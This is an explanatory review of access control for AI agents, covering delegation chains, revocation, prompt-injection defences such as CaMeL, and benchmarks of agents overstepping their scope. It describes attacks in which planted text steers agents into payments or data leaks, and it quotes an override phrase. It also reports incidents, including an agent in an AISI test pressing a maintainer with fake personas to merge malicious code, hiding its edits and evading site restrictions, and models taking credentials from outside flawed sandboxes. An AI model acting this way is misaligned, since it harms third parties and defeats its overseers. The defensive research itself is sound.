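The second condition repeats the attenuation rule. The first is new, and it settles the case of the tool. The tool tried to mark the invoice as paid because of Maya's request, so the system checks the write against her chain. Her chain doesn't include writing at that point, so the system refuses, even though the tool holds a service credential and a valid chain from Ben. Maintenance can go ahead because it starts its own chain from the tool's rights.

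Some existing defences work partly like this. Gallo argues that any successful defence against confused deputies must use some information about where a request came from, such as a random number that ties a token to one exchange. AWS's external ID also provides such information by identifying the customer whose job led to the request. Gallo accepts that object capabilities solve the problem for a single step. The problem returns when a program keeps a capability and later uses it for somebody else's request.

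C₀ contains what the requester may *cause*, which can differ from what they may do directly. For example, Maya may cause the payroll program to calculate the average salary, and a translation rule turns that right into permission for the program to read the salary file at the next step. The chain stays within its limits as long as the translation is correct. Gallo takes these rules as given, so if one permits too much, the proof still holds but the salaries may leak. Whoever writes the translation has the same responsibility as someone who writes a set-user-ID program.

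The proofs also assume that nobody can forge the evidence connecting one step to the next, and that the system checking it is trustworthy. The first paper doesn't specify how to produce that evidence. It covers only chains in which one step follows another, not tasks that split and rejoin. This excludes a lot of ordinary use, because a planner commonly sends parts of a job to several agents and combines their answers.

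In the sequel, Gallo adds limits on which agents may continue a chain. Maya's request might allow any agent on the firm's own computers or an approved supplier's. The planner could narrow this to the firm's own computers but couldn't extend it to anyone else's. Formally, if ρᵢ is the condition at step i, each new condition must imply the previous one (ρᵢ₊₁ ⇒ ρᵢ). The system classifies agents by relevant features, such as where they run, so the agent that will do the work need not be identified in advance. A condition can also compare two neighbouring agents, for example by requiring that one agent propose a payment and a different one approve it.

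The sequel describes how to produce the missing evidence from signed checkpoints, if certain assumptions about the signers hold. The guarantee still depends on tracing every effect to the request that caused it. With Hardy's compiler, a programmer could do this by reading the code. This is harder with a language model that has Maya's request, Ben's request and notes from earlier jobs in its context, because its output doesn't reliably show which of them led to a particular action.

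### Revocation along a chain

When Maya withdraws her grant to the planner, the executor and the tool should lose the rights they received through it. A forwarder would cut off everyone who depends on it, but tokens passed down the chain often keep working. Jones and colleagues state that an exchange creates no tight link between the old token and the new one. An OAuth server may pass on a revocation, but the standard doesn't require it.

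Delays can therefore add up. Suppose each token lasts an hour and the server checks only that the token it receives is still valid. Maya withdraws her grant at 10:00, just after the planner obtains a token. The executor exchanges that token for a new one shortly before 11:00, and the tool exchanges the executor's token for another shortly before 12:00. The tool can then read the files until almost 13:00. If no new token could outlast the old one, all access would end by 11:00.

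The composite-principal model has that rule and requires every grant to have an expiry time, so long jobs need regular renewals. But it checks the giver's rights only at the time of delegation, so it has the same weakness as a grant-time check on a single agent. If the firm takes away Maya's access to the contract at 10:00, the executor can still read it until 11:00, when its grant expires.

SPKI issuers keep certificates short-lived or require an online test of whether they are still valid, because SPKI has no way to declare a key bad. The test result has its own validity period, which the service intersects with those of the certificates. If the service has to confirm the planner's certificate every five minutes, everything that depends on that certificate stops working within about five minutes of its withdrawal. These checks require frequent contact with the server that answers them,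 which the signed grants otherwise make unnecessary.

Ibrahim and Li use a live record of delegations instead of a chain of fixed tokens nested inside one another. Once Maya's link to the planner is gone, the system can no longer find a route from her to the executor.

An agent may have more than one such route to its access. Suppose Maya and Ben each have a planner that uses the same search agent. Zhou and Zhang's system, VERA, removes a single link and lets a shared agent keep its access as long as another independent route remains. When Maya withdraws, the search agent can continue working for Ben. The system must then make sure the agent doesn't finish Maya's job with Ben's authority, which is the problem Gallo addresses.

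Revocation also has to deal with work in progress. Zhou and Zhang note that an agent may keep working after the agent above it has changed its plan, or repeat an operation because it never learned whether the first attempt worked. Gallo leaves open whether revocation should block only new steps, invalidate unused grants or cancel the entire chain. Cancelling the entire chain is safest for confidential files but might leave a payment recorded in one system and missing from another. How quickly one company should learn that another has withdrawn an agent's rights is still an open question, according to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*.

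### Authority drift

The same review calls it *authority drift* when a permission reaches a tool broader, harder to attribute or longer-lasting than what the user originally granted. Intersecting the rights along the delegation chain prevents the permission from becoming broader, but only if the calculation includes every link. Keeping the permission attributable and limiting how long it lasts require other measures.

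When one agent summarises a request for another, the identity of the person who made it can be lost. The planner condenses Maya's request into a short instruction, and the executor calls the tool with a credential that identifies the software it runs on but not Maya. As with Microsoft's application permissions, the file server can't identify the requester, so it can't check the call against Maya's rights.

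Authority that expires at a fixed time can outlast the task it was granted for. If the executor finishes checking the invoices at 9:40, it can still read them until 11:00. A token can also expire halfway through a task, so that the agent has to ask for another after the details of the original request have been lost. The review adds that a call may be appropriate as the first step of a task but not as the fiftieth, after several agents have passed the work on.

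The review recommends an *authorization envelope*, a record that travels with the task and sets out the permitted operations, files, recipients, time period and number of further delegations. It could expire when the task ends or after a fixed number of uses. But somebody has to write the envelope, and people give agents instructions like "triage these tickets" without specifying which tickets or what the agent may do to them. If a language model fills in the details, the envelope may be wrong from the start, and every later agent will inherit the mistake.

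The review suggests matching the check to the risk so that Maya doesn't get too many approval requests. Narrow tokens and a log are enough for routine reading. For riskier operations, the service should check both the agent and the user, and a person should approve payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. The review describes the broader agreement, that authority should be preserved and narrowed at each step, as a design intuition shared by a few early sources. Those sources haven't settled how to describe a task precisely enough for a computer to enforce and simply enough for the user to understand.

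## Do these limits protect an agent that reads untrusted text?

The basic rule, E = G ∩ P, doesn't stop prompt injection, because attackers can usually get what they want through actions the principal is allowed to take. Suppose Maya's assistant may read her mail and send messages for her. A stranger emails instructions for the assistant to forward her password reset emails to the stranger's address and then delete them. Forwarding takes two permissions, (inbox, read) and (mail, send), and deleting takes a third. Maya holds all three, so if she has granted them to the assistant, they are in E and every check succeeds.

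In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025), a programmer who helped coin the term "prompt injection", gives a similar example and lists three conditions that together make a leak possible: the agent can see private data, it reads text that outsiders can write, and it can send data out. A mail assistant meets the first two as soon as it can open the inbox, because the inbox contains both private data and text from strangers.

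The basic rule still limits the damage. The assistant can't send the stranger the salary file, because Maya can't read it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* says the severity of an attack depends on the authority available to the agent at that moment, not on how sophisticated the planted text is.

Researchers disagree about whether to call this a confused deputy. Siu and colleagues define a confused deputy as an agent that accesses something its user isn't allowed to access, which isn't the case here. They define this kind of injection separately, as an agent following an instruction from a source with no authority to give it and taking an action that doesn't serve the user's task. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) uses the older term and describes the problem as "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." The closest earlier case is cross-site request forgery,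 in which the browser used Maya's own authority for an attacker's purpose.

### An invoice with an instruction in it

*Authorization Architectures* follows one attack from a user's request to the final action. The table adds the permission check at each step.

| Step | What happens | Permission check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A user authorises a planning agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox | Passes: the user may read the inbox and may delegate this |
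| 2 | The planner opens a message that contains planted text | Passes: reading the inbox is in both G and P |
| 3 | The text asks for something else, such as a payment | None: interpreting text needs no permission |
| 4 | The planner passes the request to a finance agent and leaves out the read-only limit | Passes: the planner may give the finance agent work |
| 5 | The payment tool receives a valid credential and pays | Passes: the credential covers payments |
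| 6 | The payment service identifies the caller | Passes: the caller is genuine |

The service in step 6 can't tell that a stranger's message led to the payment.

Part of the fault lies in step 4. The user asked only for a summary, so intersecting the grants along the chain would have blocked the payment.

But suppose the user had asked the planner to pay whatever invoices were due. Every grant in the chain would then include payments, so the planted request would pass even with the whole chain intact. A delegation chain records who passed authority to whom, but not whose words prompted the agent to use it. The review therefore recommends a second record of where each piece of information came from, and a check against both records whenever the agent calls a tool.

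### Why not fix the model?

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argued that nobody can guarantee the obvious remedy, a model that ignores instructions in other people's text. The article compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack that programmers know how to prevent.

SQL is a language for querying databases. Suppose the firm's website builds an SQL query by pasting in whatever a visitor types as a name. A visitor can type a name followed by a command to delete the customer records, and the database will run it. A *parameterised query* prevents this because the website sends the query and the name to the database separately. The database then treats the name as a value, whatever characters it contains.

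A language model doesn't keep data separate from instructions, so even a well-trained model may follow instructions in a stranger's email. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. The designer of an AI agent can't eliminate this confusion, as Tymshare could by repairing its compiler, but can make it rarer and less harmful.

Designers should therefore assume that an attacker can use any tool the model can call, and should enforce the limits in ordinary code outside the model. Blocking phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" achieves little, because an attacker can always reword them. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, a language model may be the wrong choice for the system.

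Models resist these attacks much better than they used to. *Bounded Agents* (2026) cites a test of 13 leading models with 272,000 attacks, in which attacks succeeded against every model, at rates between 0.5% and 8.5%. Willison describes a July 2026 test in which none of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The agent was in "auto mode", in which software, rather than the user, decides whether to allow a risky action.

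An attacker can keep trying even when the success rate is low. At 0.5% per attempt, someone who sends 200 messages has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts are independent. The result of 0 in 720 is far better, but it covers 72 scenarios that the testers had prepared. Willison suggests an attack that might be harder to catch, because following set-up instructions is part of a coding agent's job. A software package comes with ordinary-looking instructions to download some files before running the tests, and the program that downloads them also steals data.

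### Dropping to the rights of whoever wrote the text

David C passes on a stricter rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from somebody, its privileges drop to that person's. Let Qᵢ be the rights of whoever supplied the i-th piece of text the agent has read. After n pieces, the rule is

E = G ∩ P ∩ Q₁ ∩ Q₂ ∩ … ∩ Qₙ

This looks like the formula for a delegation chain, but the extra sets belong to people who never granted the agent anything.

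Maya's colleague Ben can read and change invoices and send mail from the firm's system, but he can't open the contract or Maya's inbox. A stranger can do none of these things, although anyone can write to Maya. The table shows what Maya's assistant can do before it reads any messages and after it reads one from Ben and one from a stranger.

| Permission | Before reading | After Ben's message | After a stranger's message |
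|---|---|---|---|
| Read Maya's inbox | yes | no | no |
| Read the invoice | yes | yes | no |
| Change the invoice | yes | yes | no |
| Read the contract | yes | no | no |
| Send mail from the firm | yes | yes | no |
| Send a message to Maya | yes | yes | yes |

The assistant can follow an instruction in Ben's message to change the invoice, but Ben could have changed it himself. If the message includes a request for the contract, the assistant can't open the contract. After reading the stranger's message, the assistant can only report back to Maya, so the attack on her password reset emails fails.

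The rule works without anyone having to decide whether a message contained an instruction or whether the model followed it. Siu and colleagues set out what a more precise system would need to know, including which input held the instruction behind an action and where that input came from. They define these as ideal functions and don't claim that anyone can compute them perfectly. The intersection avoids the first question, which is the harder one, by treating every text the agent has read as a possible cause of the action.

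This protection depends on knowing who wrote each text, and a sender's address may be false. If Ben forwards a supplier's invoice, the supplier's rights have to count as well as his, and if ten people can edit a document, the rights of all ten have to count.

The rule also limits only what the assistant does next, not the information already in its context. Suppose the assistant read the contract this morning and the text is still in its context. Ben can then send a message telling it to mail him the terms, and the intersection allows this because Ben has the right to send mail. To prevent this, the system also has to track who may receive the information, as Bhatt and colleagues proposed for group conversations.

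Even the permission in the last row of the table can be dangerous. In May 2026 Willison reported a flaw in Copilot Cowork, a Microsoft agent with access to its user's files and mail. The agent could send messages to its user's own inbox without approval, and opening such a message could make the user's software contact an outside website and pass data to it. An attacker who planted instructions for the agent could use this to get download links to the user's files. The user had every right to read the files, create the links and receive the message, so limiting the agent to the user's rights gave no protection.

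Under the source rule, once the agent had read an outsider's text, it couldn't have created links to files the outsider had no right to open. But it could still have sent on any link it had created earlier.

### Low-water marks and execution history

The idea of lowering a program's rights according to what it reads is about fifty years old. In the 1970s Kenneth Biba described a *low-water-mark* policy, which gives every program and file an *integrity level*, a measure of how far people trust it not to be corrupted. Write I(s) for the level of a program and I(o) for the level of a file. When the program reads the file, its new level is

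I′(s) = min(I(s), I(o))

A program may change only files, and call only programs, at or below its own level. An accounts program that reads a stranger's low-level file drops to the low level, so it can no longer change the high-level ledger. Biba proved that, under these rules, no sequence of reads and writes can carry information from a lower level to a higher one.

If each level has all the rights of the levels below it, taking the minimum of two levels gives the same result as intersecting their rights. Intersection is more general because two people's rights often overlap without either set containing the other. For example, Maya and Ben can each open only their own inbox.

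Operating systems have implemented the policy. The BSD Kernel Interfaces Manual's *MAC_BIBA(4)* page mentions LOMAC, a component that lets a program read a less trusted file and then lowers the program's level.

Biba saw a drawback in that a program can lock itself out of files it needs by reading something below its level, and can recover only by restarting. A strict variant forbids a program to read anything below its level, which would stop a mail assistant from opening strangers' mail. A looser variant lets a program read anything and keep its level, but relies on the program to check what it reads. David C says nobody can guarantee that check when the program is a language model.

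*Access Control based on Execution History* (Abadi and Fournet, 2003) applies a similar rule to code. Each piece of code has fixed rights, based on factors such as its origin. Whenever a piece runs, the program keeps only those of its current rights that the piece also has, and it doesn't regain the others when the piece finishes. In the UC Davis example, the helper that names a system file for deletion would reduce the program's rights in this way, whereas Java's stack inspection ignored code that had already returned.

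Reading an email is an ordinary data access for most programs, but for a language model it is closer to running somebody else's code, because the text can change what the model does next. A rule about code therefore fits an agent that has only read an email.

Abadi and Fournet also provided a way to recover rights, called *Accept*. Trusted code saves its state, runs the untrusted code, checks the result and then restores at most the rights it had before. Whoever writes the check takes responsibility for it. This suits results that are easy to test, such as a file name that must lie inside a temporary folder. An assistant could use the same pattern for an amount and a due date taken from an invoice. A free-text summary is much harder to accept safely because nobody knows how to test ordinary prose reliably for hidden instructions.

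### The cost of the stricter rule

After reading one message from a stranger, Maya's assistant can't file an invoice, reply to a supplier or open the next message in her inbox. Almost every invoice comes from outside the firm, so the rule blocks most of what she wanted the assistant to do. Pistoia, Banerjee and Naumann similarly criticised history-based control for ordinary programs, saying that it is safe but may stop authorised code from running.

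A system could start a fresh copy of the assistant for every message. The system could then get through the inbox, and one stranger's text couldn't affect how it handled another's. But each copy would still lose the right to file the invoice it had just read.

Maya could instead confirm the actions that the rule would block. *Authorization Architectures* similarly recommends that an agent that has read untrusted text should need fresh authorisation before it changes anything, even if it already has the necessary tool. But people approve too much. In an Anthropic study that Willison describes, 1,053 paid developers each received one clearly dangerous request among their normal approval prompts, and only 13.6% refused it. Anthropic estimates that its automatic check would have blocked 89% of those actions. Using that check in place of Maya's confirmation would help, but it would again leave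 the decision to software that sometimes gets it wrong.

A less restrictive option is to cut off only the agent's means of sending data out. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which became available in June 2026, limits the network requests that ChatGPT can make. Planted text can still distort an answer, but an attacker has fewer ways to use it to extract private data. This is a good tradeoff for someone who mainly fears leaks, but it wouldn't suit Maya, because her assistant has to write to suppliers.

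All these measures restrict the agent as a whole. Zhou and Zhang describe a more precise aim, which is to let information influence an agent's decisions without giving that information authority. For example, the assistant should be able to learn from a supplier's invoice how much the firm owes, but it shouldn't treat the invoice as authority to award the supplier the contract.

### CaMeL

CaMeL, a design that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2025, pursues this aim by using two models. Suppose Maya asks for a summary of the month's invoices and wants it sent to her accountant. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how such a system works:

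1. A *privileged* model sees Maya's request and a description of the tools, but none of her mail. It writes a short program that finds the invoices, has them summarised, looks up the accountant's address and sends the summary.
2. An *interpreter*, the software that runs this program, calls the tools. It stores whatever they return as values, which the privileged model never sees.
3. When a step requires understanding text, the interpreter passes the text to a *quarantined* model, which has no tools. The model's answer becomes another value.
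4. The interpreter keeps a record of where each value came from and who may read it. If the program computes a new value from old ones, the record carries over.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these records against a policy. For example, it can refuse to send private data to somebody who isn't allowed to read it.

Suppose one invoice contains a planted instruction to forward the contract. Only the quarantined model reads it. That model may write a bad summary, but it can't open the contract or send anything, and the program has no step that forwards the contract. If the planted text instead gives a false address for the accountant, the check in step 5 can stop the message.

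This is like a parameterised query. The privileged model writes the query, and the invoices can only fill in its values. Each model is still as confusable as David C says, but the boundary between instructions and data is now in the interpreter. David C points readers to the CaMeL paper as an early example of protection through design. Odersky and colleagues also use a model without tools for protected text in TACIT, but planted text can still influence TACIT's main agent within the limits of that agent's capabilities.

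CaMeL also limits the agent less than the source rule does. The source rule reduces the whole agent's rights after it reads a stranger's message, whereas CaMeL restricts only the values that came from the message, so the assistant can still read the next invoice and send the summary.

### Test results

The usual test for these designs is AgentDojo, a simulated environment with 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attack goals in office work, banking, travel and the chat service Slack. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks while completing a comparable share of the tasks.

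In October 2026, Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on teams of agents. They divided AgentDojo's tools among two to four specialised agents and added a coordinating agent to assign their work. Each model faced 949 attacks under each arrangement. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
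| GPT-5.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Average | 12.9 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

The few attacks that got past CaMeL in each agent all used the same gap. In a separate demonstration, the researchers asked a coordinating agent to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague, Julie, on Slack. One agent fetched the applicants' details from a database where the researchers had planted an instruction. The coordinator correctly handled the result as a value, but pasted it into its request to the agent that sends messages. That agent's privileged model treated the whole request as trusted instructions. It wrote a program that sent the summary to Julie and also emailed it to an outside address.

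Peters-Gill and colleagues use the term *boundary laundering* for untrusted data becoming a trusted instruction as it passes from one agent to another. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each request into an instruction, which must not depend on anything a tool returned, and data, which the receiving agent's privileged model can't access. The interpreter enforces this separation using the record it already keeps of where every value came from.

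CaMeL makes agents less useful. On AssetOpsBench, a set of multi-step professional tasks for teams of agents, it lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for those two models.

With GPT-5.5, no attack succeeded even without CaMeL, so on these figures the design made the model less useful and no safer. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that stronger attacks adapted to the model might do better than those in the benchmark. The reason to use CaMeL with such a model is its guarantee, which holds whatever the attacker writes. That may well justify a loss of 13 points for an agent that makes payments, but the loss is harder to justify for one that drafts meeting notes.

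The researchers also ran every test without security policies, which switches off the checks in step 5. The results therefore show the effect of separating the plan from the data, but provide little evidence about the checks on individual values.

### What a fixed plan doesn't cover

An attacker who can't change the plan may still be able to change the values it uses. Suppose Maya asks the assistant to pay an invoice for £900, and planted text leads the quarantined model to report the amount as £9,000. The program then pays the invoice, as Maya asked, but for the wrong amount. The interpreter tracks where the amount came from, but the correct amount would also have come from the invoice. A policy can catch the error only if it has a limit or another record to check the amount against, such as the original order.

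Planted text can also determine which of the plan's existing steps run. If the program pays overdue invoices at once and files the rest, a supplier can get paid early by writing "overdue" on its invoice. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this *branch steering* and don't count it as a breach, because both branches came from the user's request. Whether it does harm depends on what the branches do.

Stricter policies can block legitimate work. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives computer-checked proofs about small agents of this kind. One of them writes a reply based on private notes, so the reply is always private too, and the check always blocks it. The proof of security holds however the quarantined model behaves, but only because the agent never sends a reply.

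*CaMeLoT* (2026) criticises CaMeL's policies as "temporally local". A check on one tool call is a poor way to express a rule about a whole task, such as paying each invoice only once. *Authorization Architectures* warns that agents with lasting memory can also lose the record of where a value came from. If the assistant saves a note from a stranger's email and the system doesn't save its source, a later session may treat the note as trusted.

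The hardest tasks for CaMeL are those that nobody can plan in advance. The privileged model has to write its program before it sees any results, so Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a description of the format of every tool's output. Even that doesn't help if Maya says, "Do what Ben asks in his email." The plan then depends on the email, and a privileged model that reads the email can be manipulated by instructions in it.

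Refusing all instructions in documents would be too strict, because Maya has a good reason to want this one followed. Siu and colleagues make the same point about an instruction to delete a file, which may be routine cleanup or an attack, depending on who gave it. The source rule suits Ben's email better than a fixed plan does. The assistant could read the email in a separate session, limited to actions that Maya has granted and that both she and Ben may take. It could then correct the invoice for him but not open the contract.

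## Why can an agent within its permissions still overstep?

Suppose Maya asks her assistant to summarise her inbox, and it also deletes the messages it classifies as unimportant. Maya has the right to delete every message she receives, so deletion is in P. If her grant to the assistant was "manage my mail", deletion is also in G. The rule E = G ∩ P therefore allows the deletion, although Maya asked only for a summary.

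A principal's rights limit what an agent may do for them, but don't indicate what the principal asked for. Let R be the set of permissions the request needs, which here is just (inbox, read). The agent can overstep if its own permissions, E, include any that aren't in R, and it can't finish the job if E lacks any that are.

Maya needs her rights for her own work, so reducing P isn't a sensible way to restrain the assistant. The remaining control is the size of G. If G contained only (inbox, read), the deletion would fail.

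R is seldom written down, since people usually state a goal and leave the method to the agent. Zhou and Zhang point out that different ways to reach the same goal can need different permissions. For example, an assistant could prepare a report from confidential records on the firm's own computers or by sending the records to an outside service, and permission for the first doesn't cover the second.

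An agent can also overstep without causing harm. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a user, Emily, who asks an agent to suggest which emails she could archive or delete. The agent returns a list, but it has already archived several threads and deleted a few messages. The deleted messages were promotions, so Emily lost nothing important, but the agent still made a decision she had kept for herself.

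### A test built from real cases

Zhang and colleagues collected 44 documented cases in which an agent exceeded its instructions. They used these to build 286 tasks, each with an instruction, criteria for completing it and a list of actions that the instruction doesn't authorise. In one task, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and lets it consult a forum, but the instruction doesn't authorise posting a reply from the user's account.

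The researchers deliberately left these actions technically possible, so the agent had permission for every overstep in the results, and only the request ruled it out. They also made sure an agent could complete each task without overstepping. They ran the tasks with four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three harnesses, for a total of 6,864 runs.

Agents overstepped in 19.2% of the runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 combinations of model, effort and harness. It was 19.1% when the agent completed its task, so a developer who checks only whether tasks were completed would miss the problem.

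| Comparison | Runs with an overstep |
|---|---|
| Low reasoning effort / high reasoning effort | 19.3% / 19.1% |
| Overstep causes direct harm / causes none | 17.9% / 20.8% |
| Malicious injection / ordinary pressure | 17.6% / 23.5% |
| Agent consulted the user first / didn't | 14.0% / 21.6% |

The first two differences could be due to chance, but the last two are too large for that. The third is the most useful for judging defences. In matched tasks, ordinary pressures led agents to overstep more often than planted instructions did, so protection against prompt injection would leave much of the problem in place. These pressures included a vague instruction, an old instruction that no longer applied, and an approved procedure with more steps than an available shortcut.

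The lower rate among agents that consulted the user doesn't prove that asking prevents oversteps, because the agents chose when to ask. The user was also simulated, always answered, and was instructed to refuse any unauthorised action the agent proposed. Real people can be unavailable or approve things out of habit.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that someone who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to overstep in one of them. That is too strong for ordinary use, because every task includes a pressure that the researchers chose because it tends to make agents overstep, and in 118 of the 286 tasks that pressure is malicious. On the other hand, the test misses any overstep that isn't on the task's list. The figure is better for comparing agents than for predicting how often Maya's assistant will overstep.

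### A cybersecurity test that reached real people

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests what new models can do, including whether they could help with cyberattacks. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a challenge in which agents had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the internet.

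Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that nine of the 10 runs were among the 43 that used Anthropic's Mythos 5. The tenth was one of 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The other five models had no such incidents in their 44 runs.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several people and used fake accounts in their names to press a maintainer to approve the code. When somebody challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

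AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, so they reached the outside world without breaking out of the test environment. AISI also hadn't told them to avoid using the internet in this way, because such instructions hadn't seemed necessary before. But GitHub, which hosted the project, confirmed that some of the activity violated its terms of service, and the agent used the anonymity network Tor to get round some of the site's restrictions.

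In some runs, a faulty prompt made the overstepping worse by leading the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond the intended task. But agents also overstepped in runs with correct instructions. AISI can't yet say how far the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

The grant was much larger than the task needed. Downloading tools from a list of approved sites doesn't require permission to open accounts or send messages. AISI has since begun building finer network controls for these tests, and it now requires testers to justify internet access.

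### Credentials outside a test sandbox

A *sandbox* is an isolated environment that limits which files, tools and networks a program can reach. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O’Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a test in which Anthropic gives its models routine jobs inside sandboxes with deliberate weaknesses. Something outside each sandbox, such as a file or a credential, would help the model finish the job.

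*Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report, says the test has 26 kinds of faulty sandbox and more than 1,700 scenarios. The task descriptions may stress urgency or include a request to search for something, but none includes a request to leave the sandbox or permission to use anything outside it.

Anthropic counts reaching outside separately from the more serious step of using what is there without reasonable authorisation. Mythos 5 took that step in 25.8% of scenarios and Mythos 5.1 in 12.7%. The newest models, Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 series, took it in between 0.6% and 1.6% of scenarios, but still reached or tried to reach outside in 21% to 32%. Anthropic hasn't fully established why the newer models do better, and it warns that these rates don't show how often either happens in real use.

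In this test, unlike the other two, the model's permissions didn't allow the act. The credential was outside those permissions but within the model's authority, because the sandbox failed to keep the model away from it. A narrower grant wouldn't have helped, since the existing grant already excluded the credential. The remedy is to repair the sandbox.

### Why telling the agent isn't enough

Clear instructions reduce overstepping. When Anthropic told its models what kind of sandbox they were in, what they weren't allowed to reach, and that they should stop and report if they lacked access, the models reached outside the sandbox 68% to 96% less often. For the newest models, the rate fell to about 2% or less.

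Written instructions were less effective in *BABA-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that act for medical patients over long tasks. The instructions told agents when they had to get consent, and agents read them in 76% of runs. Agents still breached permission in 29% of those runs, for example by scheduling care that the patient hadn't agreed to, compared with 39% of runs in which they hadn't read the instructions.

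Among runs that achieved everything the task required, those with a breach took 80 steps, compared with 56 for those without, so these agents weren't taking shortcuts. Reading the instructions may have helped somewhat, but this can't be determined by comparing agents that read them with agents that didn't, because the agents chose whether to read.

Removing out-of-scope actions from an agent's options is a more reliable way to keep it within its delegated scope. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) reports simulations with several agents. In one of the arrangements where the agents competed and the out-of-scope action was listed among their options, Claude Sonnet 4.5 exceeded its delegated scope in all 52 runs. When the action wasn't listed, no model took it, although one model often returned no text, which explains some of its good results.

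### Limiting the task or the resources

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways to narrow the authority granted to an agent. *Task scoping* specifies what the agent may do for the user, such as drafting a financial report. *Resource scoping* specifies which files, tools and services the agent may use or change.

A limit on the task is closer to what Maya means, but ordinary code can't easily enforce it, because "summarise my inbox" doesn't correspond to a fixed list of operations. A limit on resources is easier to enforce, since an operating system can make a folder read-only whatever the model outputs. South and colleagues therefore recommend starting with resource limits and adding task limits written in everyday language. Resource limits also restrict tasks indirectly, because an assistant with no access to the payment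 service can't pay anyone.

Few people want to write such limits in a formal language, so South and colleagues propose three steps:

1. The user writes a sentence. In their example, the agent may read and write in the directories about "projectAlpha" but may not open the financial folders.
2. A language model turns the sentence into a formal policy. It lists the project's directories and explicitly denies access to a folder called "financials2023".
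3. The user reviews the policy, corrects it if necessary and approves it.

After the third step, ordinary software enforces the policy, so nobody has to rely on a model's reading of the sentence while the agent works. But the user has to catch any mistakes in the translation, and some are hard to see. Suppose the policy allows everything in the project's directory except "financials2023". The policy is correct when the user reviews it, but if a colleague adds "financials2024" in January, the agent can read that too. A policy that listed the permitted folders and denied everything else would avoid this. South and colleagues leave it to later work to test how reliably models do the translation.

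Some requests have limits that can't be expressed by choosing which resources an agent may access. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tasks, the user asks an agent to send the dates of some performances to a booking agent. The task requires permission to read the show records and to send a message, but the same two permissions also allow the agent to send the guest lists and ticket barcodes in those records. The user could avoid this by putting the dates in a separate file, but would have to think of it beforehand.

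People may also disagree about where the limit is. In one run of that task, the agent sent the dates along with the venue, the city, the ticket tier and a short memo. A human reviewer considered the additions an overstep, while the language model that judged the runs considered them part of the context.

### Deriving the grant from a plan or a request

Reviewing a policy for every request could be as much work for Maya as doing some of the jobs herself. Several systems, including MiniScope, Conseca and Progent, try to derive or enforce a narrow grant with less work from the user. Zhou and Zhang's survey compares them.

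| System | How it limits the agent | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| MiniScope | Selects permissions that cover a proposed plan | The plan, and how finely the services divide their permissions |
| Conseca | Derives a policy from context that somebody has designated as trusted | The choice of trusted context, and how well it defines the task |
| Progent | Checks each tool call against a policy and requires approval to widen it | Who may update the policy, and an accurate account of what each tool does |

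MiniScope produces a small grant for a plan, but the plan may already go beyond the request. If the assistant plans to read Maya's messages and then archive the ones it summarised, the permissions that cover the plan include archiving, and somebody still has to notice that Maya didn't ask for it. The services also limit how small the grant can be. If a mail service offers only a single "read and manage mail" permission, MiniScope can't grant reading alone.

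Conseca's approach suits an assistant that reads mail from strangers, because if the trusted context is Maya's request and the firm's address book, nothing in a message can widen the policy. But the policy can't be clearer than the context. If Maya says "deal with my inbox", neither the request nor the address book settles whether the assistant may delete anything.

Progent checks tool calls while the agent works. A policy might let the agent send mail, but only to the accountant. The check depends on how the policy describes the tool, so if a tool called "tidy folder" also deletes duplicates, a policy that describes it as a way to move files will allow the deletions.

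Another system, Task Shield, checks whether each action contributes to the user's task. Zhou and Zhang note that this check tests relevance and doesn't grant authority. In AISI's incident, the agent tried to plant malicious code because, according to AISI, it was trying to solve the challenge, so a check on relevance alone might have let the attempt through.

### Approval requests and unfinished work

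A narrow grant sometimes blocks work the user wants. Coding agents completed slightly fewer repairs under CapScope, which gives each agent separate permissions, than under ambient authority, and they took more than twice as long.

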